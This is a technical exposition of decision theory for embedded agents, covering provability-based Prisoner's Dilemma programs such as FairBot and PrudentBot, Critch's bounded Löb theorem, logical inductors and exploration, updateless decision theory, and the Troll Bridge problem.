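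FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would give it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without being anyone's partner. They jokingly give the example of a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but won't, which nobody would feel obliged to repay by infecting friends.

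Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and nobody can exploit it.

The models M₀ (where PA is inconsistent) and M₁ (where PA merely proves that it is) show why the second condition needs the stronger system. Let M₂ be the next kind of model, in which PA proves that it proves its own inconsistency, but doesn't prove the inconsistency itself. For the programs here, "PA proves S" is true in one kind of model if S is true in all the kinds before it. Their moves can therefore be worked out from left to right:

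| Players | M₀ | M₁ | M₂ | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |

PrudentBot really defects against DefectBot, but it cooperates in the model M₀, so PA can't prove that it defects. PA+1 can, because its extra axiom excludes M₀. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would fail its own test and defect against a copy of itself.

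Barasz and colleagues also prove that PrudentBot's test needs a third program, such as DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent checks only what its opponent does against the agent itself. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's checks then give the same results for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so it cooperates with both.

No modal agent does best against every opponent. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. There is also a series of slower and slower FairBots, which require a proof that the opponent cooperates from increasingly strong consistency axioms. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach cooperation with FairBots far enough along this series.

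### Cooperation with a limit on proof length

FairBot as defined above searches through infinitely many proofs, so no computer could run it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies FairBotₖ, which checks only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of this program would do against each other. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

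If k is large enough, the copies cooperate. To prove this, Critch needed a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length. Let □ₙS mean "S has a proof of at most n symbols", and let ℰ(n) be a bound on the number of symbols needed to prove that a given n-symbol proof exists.

**Critch's theorem.** Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than ℰ(c log k) for every constant c. If the system proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number K such that it proves p(k) for all k greater than K.

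The logarithm arises because a single general proof covers every k. A proof for one particular k only has to add that number at the end, which takes about log k symbols. For large k, this is well within the limit f(k). The proof system must therefore allow numbers to be written efficiently, for example in binary, and long expressions to be abbreviated instead of repeated. Critch expects ℰ(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed theorem prover.

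For two copies of FairBotₖ, let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate, and let f(k) = k. The code of FairBotₖ guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the copies find it and cooperate. The theorem then implies that p(k) is provable for all large k.

Critch extends the result to programs that are not copies. Such a program has its own limit k, plus an allowance G(ℓ) that grows with the length ℓ of the opponent's source code. It is "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever there is a proof within this combined limit that the opponent cooperates. Any two G-fair programs cooperate if their own limits are both large enough and G satisfies

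G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ),

where f grows faster than ℰ(c log k) for every c but more slowly than k. If ℰ(n) is proportional to n, one can take f(k) = (log₂ k)². The condition becomes G(ℓ) > 6ℓ², so an opponent with 1,000 symbols of code requires an allowance of more than 6 million symbols.

The theorem states only that some threshold exists for the programs' own limits, without giving its value.

Critch imagines two FairBots that run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. Neither printout can affect the other, so a causal decision theorist would say that either program could gain by printing D. But FairBot finds no proof of cooperation for a program that prints D against it, so no program can get the 3 points for defecting against a cooperating FairBot.

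The two limits may be very different, so Critch's theorem also covers a weak predictor and a strong agent. A predictor counts as G-fair if it fills the box whenever it proves that the agent one-boxes, using a proof limit that allows for the length of the agent's code. If the agent also takes one box whenever it proves that the box is full, and both limits are above the threshold, it gets the million however much stronger it is than the predictor. The agent in Agent Simulates Predictor does not meet this condition, because it would take both boxes if it proved that the box was full.

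## Using probabilities where proof is missing

A decision can be easy even when the agent cannot prove what reward each option gives. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of pi. Calculating that digit is probably infeasible, so the agent will not find a proof in time. But if it cannot guess such digits better than chance, it should value the second option at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

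The natural proposal is to let the agent assign probabilities to statements that it has not proved. For each action a, it calculates the expected payoff given that it takes a:

E(U() | A() = a) = the sum, over all payoffs u, of u × P(U() = u and A() = a) / P(A() = a)

It then takes the action with the highest figure. The agent can still use proofs. If it is certain that "A() = a → U() = u", the formula gives u, provided that P(A() = a) is not zero. In Newcomb's problem, the agent no longer has to prove that the predictor's program returns the same value as its own. It takes one box if it is 90% sure of this, whichever action it considers.

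### Acts of probability zero

The standard laws of probability leave no room for uncertainty about logical facts. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If this is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same rule, a reasoner that knows its own code gives probability 1 to the action it will take and 0 to all the others. The formula for conditional probability then divides zero by zero for every action it will not take.

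An agent that uses probabilities can fail in the same way as a proof searcher. If it is certain it won't take an action, it can expect any payoff from that action, just as a proof searcher that has proved it won't take an action can prove any payoff for it. Benson-Tilsen points out that an agent could become certain of this by reasoning about its own probabilities. If it knows enough about them, it may deduce what it expects from each action, and from this which actions it won't take.

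The obvious counterpart of the diagonal step is a rule that the agent immediately takes any action with probability 0. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this is enough. In a framework that Paul Christiano and colleagues developed in 2013 for probabilities over logical statements, the rule may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

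### Drescher's example

Gary Drescher showed with an example that such a probability is of little use. Action A yields 10 if a statement G is false and 0 if G is true, while action B always yields 5. G is the statement "the agent gives G a probability below 0.1".

Christiano's framework requires the agent to be certain of any true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly above or below a given number. The agent therefore can't give G a probability below 0.1, because it would then be certain that P(G) < 0.1, and so certain of G. It can't give G a probability above 0.1 either, because it would then be certain that G is false. So P(G) is exactly 0.1.

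On that figure, A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the agent should take it. But the formula uses the probability of G *given A*. Drescher lets the agent be sure of choosing B and still assign G a probability above 0.5 given A. If that probability is 0.6, A is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent chooses B, as it expected to.

These beliefs are coherent. To see this, give A a small ordinary probability of 0.001:

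| | G true | G false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Takes B | 0.0994 | 0.8996 | 0.999 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Every row and column adds up, and P(G given A) is 0.0006 / 0.001 = 0.6. The first row can shrink towards zero without changing that ratio. The framework's requirement about the agent's own probabilities doesn't help, because it need not hold conditional on an act of probability zero.

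This example does not involve Löb's theorem. In the 5-and-10 problem, a proof searcher with the wrong lists must take the 5, but here the laws of probability only allow the mistake. The agent could just as coherently set P(G given A) to 0.1 and take A. Drescher concluded that something beyond coherence would have to determine which probabilities the agent should use.

### Doubts about the hardware

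Arguably, no real agent is certain what it will do, since it can't be certain that its hardware works. According to Demski and Garrabrant, this uncertainty makes the conditional expectation well defined but not reasonable. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. It therefore expects terrible results from going right. If this is why it goes left, it is avoiding the right path because of damage that wouldn't be present if it chose that path deliberately.

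A reader of the online presentation *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) suggested that the agent should leave an infinitesimal chance ε of taking the other action. If it proved that action 5 yields 5 and action 10 yields 0, it would take 5 with probability 1 − ε and expect 5 − 5ε. But it would get 5 + 5ε on average, so the proof's conclusion would be false, and Löb's theorem could not make it true.

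Garrabrant replied that this was no longer just uncertainty, because the agent actually takes the other action with some probability. He also thought that the fix relied on a clean boundary between the agent and the world. In his example, the agent has a twin with the same code and the same choice, and both get 0 if they act differently. If p is the probability of taking 10, the agent can prove that its payoff is 5 + 5p, since its twin does the same. If it can also prove that the twin takes 5, it gets a second formula, 5 − 5p. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two conflicting formulas falls back on action 5. Both would then take 5, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that the twin takes 5. The reader objected that the twin's action is also partly random, so the agent could prove neither formula.

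### Prices instead of proofs

Any version of the proposal needs a way to compute probabilities that improve as the agent thinks. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues supplied one in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat each sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. The share's price on day n is the sentence's probability on that day. A theorem prover publishes more theorems every day.

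The traders in this market are programs that place orders based on the day's prices. Each must be efficient, meaning its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Very roughly, the construction merges more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing to gain by trading.

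This condition implies, among other things, that a price can't swing between 40 and 60 cents forever, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If nobody can predict distant digits of pi efficiently, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use the price of "the opponent cooperates" until it has a proof. These guarantees apply only in the long run, and early prices can be almost anything.

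### Bets that never come due

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a post by Garrabrant, gives an agent of this kind a new 5-and-10 problem every day. The agent uses that day's probabilities to calculate the expected payoff of each action, conditional on taking it, and takes the action with the higher one. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent keeps taking 5 instead of learning to take 10.

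In his construction, a single trader starts with most of the money in the market. Suppose it bets that taking 5 pays 5 and that taking 10 would pay 0, where each bet is void unless the agent takes that action. The agent takes 5, so the first bet is correct and the second is void. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

Better-informed traders can't profit from the market's mistake. A conditional bet is a combination of ordinary shares. Suppose a share in "A = 10" costs 2 cents and a share in "A = 10 and U = 10" costs 0.2 cents, which implies only a 10% chance that taking 10 pays 10. A trader who knows that taking 10 would pay 10 buys 100 of the 0.2-cent shares for 20 cents and sells 10 of the 2-cent shares for 20 cents. If the agent took 10, this trader would collect $100 and owe $10. But the agent takes 5, so all the shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing.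 The market therefore satisfies the definition of a logical inductor, although its prices give a wrong estimate of the better action every day.

A commenter noted that provability solves this case. The agent takes 10 if the inductor gives probability 1 to everything the theorem prover has already proved and keeps its probabilities consistent with propositional logic. However, Garrabrant's example represents problems in which the agent can't prove the payoffs in time and has to generalise from experience.

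Another participant suggested funding traders before each decision to bet on every action, so that the market gives each action a probability of at least ε. Someone replied that this wouldn't make the rich trader lose money, because it loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes 10, not if the market just assigns that action some probability.

### Exploration

In the standard remedy, the agent takes each action at random with a small probability ε. The conditional bets are then settled from time to time, so a trader that is wrong about action 10 loses its money. In the long run, the agent takes 10 in all but a small share of the rounds.

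Exploration and the diagonal step both stop an agent from being sure that it won't take an action. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing exploration by making the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too certain of its choice. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

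In a sound system, the agent never has to carry out the diagonal step, because including it is enough to rule out the proofs. Exploration, by contrast, works only if the agent actually takes actions it thinks are bad. An agent that makes many decisions will eventually cause a disaster by exploring, and Garrabrant mentions the case of an agent that shuts itself off and so can't learn from the mistake.

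He considers a different problem more serious. An agent can now take an action either because it expects the best result from it or because a random draw selected it, and a predictor may respond differently to these. In his example, the agent gets a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one if the predictor expects it to take 5. The predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. To put numbers on this, let the payoff be the number of the action, plus 100 times the probability that the day's prices give to the agent's taking 5:

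| Agent's habit | Probability of 5 | Payoff if it takes 5 | Payoff if it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| Almost always 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

Whatever its habit, the agent gets 5 more by taking 10, because the prediction does not depend on whether it is about to explore. It therefore learns to take 10 and gets about 11 a round, although a habit of taking 5 would get it about 104. Similarly, an exploring agent learns to defect against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The opponent does not foresee the agent's random defections, so they bring the agent a higher payoff than cooperating. The agent then defects more often, and the opponent comes to expect it.

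This repeats the argument for two-boxing, except that the agent relies on experience instead of reasoning. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant says that a true source of private randomness effectively lets an agent implement causal decision theory. Readers who accept that theory will see no fault in the result. But for researchers who want the agent to take one box, exploration fixes one problem and creates another, because the agent learns to take both boxes.

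In an everyday version from Demski and Garrabrant, an excellent judge of character interviews an applicant for a job as a security guard. A random theft might benefit the applicant, since the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but the interviewer would notice a settled willingness to steal and reject the applicant. Someone who learned about theft only from random trials would conclude that stealing is worthwhile. An environment can also mislead a learner by punishing exploration. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats that as simply unfair and distinguishes it from the Troll Bridge problem, which depends on the agent's respect for logic.

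### Knowing too much to choose well

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns facts that the agent would do better to ignore. The agent knows a random bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor doesn't know b, but is otherwise powerful enough to foresee even when the agent will explore. As before, the agent gets a reward equal to the number of its action. If b is 1, it also gets a large extra reward, say 100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would take 5 if b were 0.

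The best plan is to take 10 when b is 1 and 5 when b is 0, which pays 110 or 5, an average of 57.5. An agent that learns b before comparing actions takes 10 in both cases and always gets 10. When b is 1, it can't affect what it would have done if b were 0, and when b is 0, there is no large reward to win. Before learning b, the same agent would have wanted to commit to the better plan. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who keep quiet even when they have no secret so that their silence reveals nothing when they do have one.

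Updateless decision theory solves such problems by judging actions with the probabilities the agent had before the observation (its prior). Demski and colleagues distinguish two versions. UDT 1.0 picks the action that would be the best response to the current observation, while UDT 1.1 picks a whole policy. Both follow the better plan here, but they can differ when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press but always knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. Under UDT 1.0, the agent presses red if it thinks the other press has a probability above 2/3 of being red regardless of what it presses now. Under UDT 1.1, it compares the pairs of presses and chooses two greens.

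Policy selection is difficult for an agent that uses a logical inductor, because the agent must decide which day's prices to judge policies by. Late prices may already include the fact that the agent should ignore. Early prices may be nearly arbitrary, because the inductor has not had time to correct them, and Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible".

A variant of a problem called counterfactual mugging illustrates what a good solution would do. The agent first sees some trial tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. A predictor then tosses the coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads.

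- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after these particular trial tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability h of heads. It should pay if 10h is less than 100(1 − h), which means if h is below 10/11.
- If the predictor averages over all the trial tosses that the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

The agent should use a piece of information exactly when the predictor's reasoning takes it into account. Demski and colleagues want the same behaviour from an agent that learns by computing. The difficulty is defining what such an agent "observes" when it thinks for longer.

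Sam Eisenstat's answer is to treat the inductor's full list of prices each day as the observation. A sentence that describes the whole list is too long for any trader to have traded yet, so Eisenstat can choose its price freely. He requires today's price of a sentence to equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. For instance, a price of 0.5 today could reflect equal chances of 0.3 and 0.7 tomorrow. Every price change then counts as ordinary conditioning on an observation.

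But these rules also allow the inductor to assign probability one to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's. Any actual change would then have probability zero, which is the same problem that arose with untaken actions. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further constraints of this kind would make UDT workable for such agents. Their proofs cover a more idealised case and concern whether an agent would want to rewrite its own code. An agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For UDT 1.0, they need stronger assumptions. One is roughly that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

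### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues do without probabilities for untaken actions. Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It sees only the reward of the option it took, and the theory doesn't assign any reward to the others. The agent considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

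- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so a hypothesis that loses its wealth can always bid again later. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards on average in the long run.

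Suppose this agent faces the 5-and-10 problem, with the payoffs scaled to 0.5 and 1. The hypothesis "take 10, and get 1" is correct in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent must estimate its reward as at least 1, and to earn that much on average it has to take 10 almost always. Garrabrant's rich trader has no equivalent here, because a hypothesis can't block an action by predicting that it would turn out badly. It can only recommend an action with a higher predicted reward, and it loses wealth if that prediction is false.

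The same argument shows that the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The claim that taking one box yields the million holds whenever the agent tests it against an accurate predictor, while a claim that taking both boxes yields more fails. The guarantee requires one-boxing to yield the million every time, so it does not cover a predictor that wrongly predicts the agent's choice.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a problem that no logically omniscient agent can solve. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would always prefer the other option. The bounded agent settles on the first option, because the second gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

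An agent that minimised regret would compare its reward with the reward it would have received from the untaken option, which is 1 here. It could keep its regret low only by randomising, which can reduce the rewards it actually gets. For this reason, Oesterheld and colleagues reject random exploration as a requirement of rationality, though they suspect that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build the kind of agent they propose.

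Their results describe only the long run, and they don't predict whether two such agents will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents can learn to cooperate, but they can also settle close to any other pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee alone. With the payoffs used earlier, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting and gets 2 from mutual cooperation.

### Learning to predict one's own actions

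More recently, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) returned to conditioning on actions in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment but treats its own actions as external inputs. Their variant, joint AIXI, uses one distribution to predict the whole history, including its own actions, and conditions on each action when it plans. The distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero.

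Joint AIXI can still fail to learn. In the simplest environment Wyeth and Hutter consider, each reward repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of the next reward, even though the pattern would be obvious to a person. In deterministic environments, the agent avoids this failure if it rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, which they otherwise might not. Wyeth and Hutter chose the sequences to make learning fail and don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce them, so the result shows a gap in the guarantees but not that the agent would actually fail.

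*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar rule to learning among several agents. Each agent conditions on its own actions to estimate their consequences, including what those actions reveal about the rest of the world. The result is an "embedded best response".

### May a deliberating agent predict itself?

All these designs except Oesterheld and colleagues' let an agent assign probabilities to its own actions while choosing between them. Philosophers have long disputed whether this makes sense. *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a blog post on the dispute, lists Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn among those who say it doesn't, and James Joyce and Alan Hájek among those who say it does.

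Levi argues that if you are certain you won't do something, it is not an option for you. A rational agent that could predict itself would be certain not to take any option it judged inferior, so it could choose only between options it judged equally good. Spohn argues that probabilities for one's own acts have no role in a decision and that bets can't reveal them. If someone offers you a bet that you will raise your arm, your answer depends on whether the stake is worth the effort, because you can win by raising it.

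Hájek replies that people have plenty of evidence about their own choices. If a bet changes the act it is about, that is a reason to distrust bets as a measure of belief, not to deny the belief. Joyce addresses the worry that an agent might do something merely because it thinks it probably will. He agrees that this would be a fallacy, but says that act probabilities "wash out" when the agent calculates an act's value. That value depends on how probable each state of the world is given the act, not on how probable the act is.

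Drescher's example supports Joyce about the formula but shows that act probabilities matter in another way. Since P(G) is 0.1, the probability of "G and A" can't exceed 0.1. For A to look worse than B, P(G given A) must be above 0.5, which is possible only if the agent gives A a probability below 0.2. The calculation doesn't use this low probability, but the agent could not coherently undervalue A without it. Banning act probabilities, as Levi and Spohn propose, would not help, because the agent would then have to take P(G given A) as a basic judgement, and P(G) = 0.1 would place no limit on it.

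Garrabrant's problem with the prediction is harder for Levi and Spohn, because part of the payoff is the agent's own probability of taking 5. An agent without such a probability could not calculate the payoffs of its options. The blog post makes a similar point against Joyce using the example of Bob, who enjoys defying predictions. He does whatever is forecast as unlikely and refuses to do whatever is forecast as likely. It is therefore sensible for Bob to consider his beliefs about what he will probably do, and no forecast that he sees can be reliably right about him.

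The diagonal step is Bob's rule applied to proofs. It gives Levi part of what he wants, because the guarded agent can't rule out any of its options before it acts, so all of them stay open in his sense. An agent that uses probabilities has no equally easy protection. It can keep an option open by giving it a small probability, but it has to take that option sometimes to find out whether its opinion of it is right.

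## A bridge that is safe only if the agent's logic is consistent

An agent can keep all its options open and still misjudge one of them. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents a decision problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which an agent rejects a good option because it has proved that the option would be disastrous. The agent wants to get across a river. The bridge is the best route and pays 10, while staying off it and wading through the stream pays 0. A troll under the bridge knows the agent's code and blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". In the simplest version, the only dumb reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent, and the agent then gets −10:

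```
def U():
    if A() == stay:
        return 0
    if PA is inconsistent:
        return -10
    return 10
```

The agent uses the best-first search, with a provability oracle:

```
def A():
    for u in (10, 0, -10):
        if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = u": return cross
        if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = u": return stay
    return stay
```

PA is consistent, so a program that always crosses gets 10. This agent stays off the bridge. To see why, let L be the statement "A() = cross → U() = −10". The following argument, which PA can carry out, shows that if L is provable, then L is true:

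1. Assume that PA proves L, and that the agent crosses.
2. PA proves that staying pays 0, so the search ends by the time it reaches that statement. Since the agent crossed, it must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that crossing pays 0.
3. Either proof contradicts L unless the agent stays, so PA proves A() ≠ cross.
4. PA therefore also proves "A() = cross → U() = 10", because the "if" part is refuted. This is the first statement the agent asks about, so PA can prove that the agent crosses. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
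5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves L. The agent finds a payoff of −10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If PA is sound, the agent finds no other payoffs, so it stays.

In the write-up, Demski infers the inconsistency of PA directly from step 3, and readers supplied step 4. Another reader noticed that Demski applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. We can't infer "if X, then B" from "if X, then □B → B". If we could, taking X to be □B → B would give (□B → B) → B for every B, which PA does not prove. The version above avoids this problem by making the crossing part of L, so no assumption is left when Löb's theorem is applied.

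### Why the search order is not to blame

Trying the highest payoffs first protects an agent in the 5-and-10 problem. The agent at the bridge does this too, and it still fails.

The proof of L also doesn't work by refuting L's "if" part, which would make L worthless. PA can't prove A() ≠ cross, because the agent would then cross. PA also proves no other payoff for crossing, so L looks like a meaningful claim about what crossing would lead to. The agent crosses only in models of PA where PA is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up in all of them.

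This proof is similar to the one for the problem with three outcomes, where the best action yielded its payoff only if PA did not rule it out. In that problem, the payoff depended on what PA could prove about the agent. Here it depends only on the action and a fixed fact of arithmetic, so the problem is fair in the sense of the optimality theorem for modal UDT. A stronger axiom helps, as the theorem implies. An agent that reasons in PA+1, which includes the consistency of PA, can prove that crossing yields 10, so it crosses. But the troll is supposed to test the agent's own logic. If the troll checks the consistency of PA+1, the same five steps work with PA+1 in place of PA.

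One reader suspected that the argument depends on what the agent does when its search finds nothing, and suggested an agent that crosses by default. With the search above, the default makes no difference, because the agent always finds the payoff for staying before the default would apply. For designs where the default matters, Demski would have the troll also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. He thought the proof would then work again, but he had not checked it in detail.

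### Short proofs and genuine consequences

Eisenstat's example began as an answer to a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about logical counterfactuals. According to the conjecture, ψ is a genuine consequence of supposing φ if "φ → ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ → not ψ". Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter" and "genuine consequence" undefined. He proposed the shorter proof only as a sufficient condition, so a genuine consequence need not have a short proof.

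The idea is attractive because it gets the plain 5-and-10 problem right, where the intended proofs are the short ones.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers it with the world described earlier, in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10". PA has no such proof, so the agent settles for the 5 that action 2 pays. But PA does prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0":

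1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. By the code of U(), PA is consistent.
2. Since the agent took action 1, its search succeeded, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that U() = 10.
4. U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

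PA does not prove the opposite conditional, "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0", because in a model where PA is inconsistent, the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. The original conditional has a proof of only a few lines. With the limited search described earlier, the opposite conditional is also provable, but its proof is far longer.

The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would really have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Most people would expect the action to have yielded 10 and PA to have still been consistent. Someone less sure might divide their confidence between the two payoffs, but the conjecture implies with certainty that the payoff would have been 0, which is the less plausible of the two.

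The proof runs backwards, from the action to the search that caused it. To suppose an event, causal decision theorists cut the arrows leading into it in a causal diagram, so that only its effects can change. The counterexample shows that logic has no established equivalent of this cut. Proof length measures how hard a statement is to derive, and a derivation can be easy from cause to effect or from effect to cause.

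*Troll Bridge* has the same structure, with different payoffs and an added story. A later post, *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, tried to rescue the conjecture by adding to the supposition the facts one wants to hold fixed, even if they contradict it. In Eisenstat's world, one would reason from "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1" together. These premises are inconsistent, so every statement follows from them, but some have shorter proofs than others. U() = 10 follows at once from the code, while the shortest known proof of U() = 0 has to include a proof of Gödel's theorem. The revised conjecture therefore correctly favours 10.

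Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. In the discussion of *a new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, he says there was "nothing deep" about it, since it is easy to generate statements that are difficult to evaluate. One can make a true consequence hard to prove without changing what depends on what. *Counterfactual Induction* still uses proof length, as the basis for a variant of logical induction. This variant gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but it requires a more general notion than probability.

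### An agent that could take the risk

The proof-based agent acts only on proofs. It can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe, and it stays off. Demski doesn't criticise it for staying off, but he thinks it should be uncertain what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is sure of disaster.

An agent that weighs probabilities has no such excuse. Suppose it gets −10 if the bridge blows up and thinks this has a 1% chance of happening. Crossing is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it should cross. Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability 0 to anything that its logic refutes, and so probability 1 to anything that it proves. It decides by these rules:

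- If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses.
- If it gives staying probability 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if they are equal.

The first two rules are the diagonal step for probabilities. This time the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Let L again be "A() = cross → U() = −10", and reason in the agent's logic:

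1. Assume that L is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crossed either because it gave crossing probability 0 or because it expected more from crossing than from staying.
3. It is certain of L, so if crossing has any probability at all, its expected payoff is −10. Staying is worth 0. The agent can't have expected more from crossing.
4. So it gave crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge.

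L follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem L is provable. The agent is therefore certain of L, so it values crossing at −10 and does not cross.

The result hardly depends on the numbers. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in the explosion, an agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure that the bridge would blow up. Demski's agent still stays, because once it finds the proof it treats the explosion as certain, however unlikely it thought an explosion was before.

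Changing the rule for ties doesn't help either, since the troll can punish crossing on a tie too. Having the agent sometimes cross at random to see what happens also fails, because the troll can count that as a dumb reason, and a similar proof shows that crossing on any given round leads to an explosion.

### Agents that have not seen every proof

Unlike a perfect reasoner, a real one doesn't accept every theorem at once, but Demski claims that the argument requires only that the agent accept the proofs it sees and eventually see this one.

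A reader objected that an agent with a rough estimate, such as a 99% chance that the bridge is safe, would cross. Demski answered that a proof overrides an estimate. Once the agent has found the proof of L, it is certain of L.

The reader's later, better objection was that the proof might not exist. Step 3 assumes that if L has a proof, the agent is certain of L. An agent with limited time might not have found the proof yet, and could cross because it still expects 10. Its crossing would then not indicate that anything was wrong, so L would not follow from its own provability. Replacing "L is provable" with "the agent's search finds a proof of L" restores step 3, but the search can find only finitely many proofs, and Löb's theorem is about a system that contains all of PA.

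Demski agreed that one has to use the second reading. He replied that an agent with a limited search can still apply a version of Löb's theorem to itself, and pointed to Critch's work on proofs of limited length. This version covers arguments of this form when the limit is large enough, but Demski conceded that a limited search might not find the right proof. So the objection does not show that limited agents in general avoid the problem, but it does mean that the argument has to be checked for each design.

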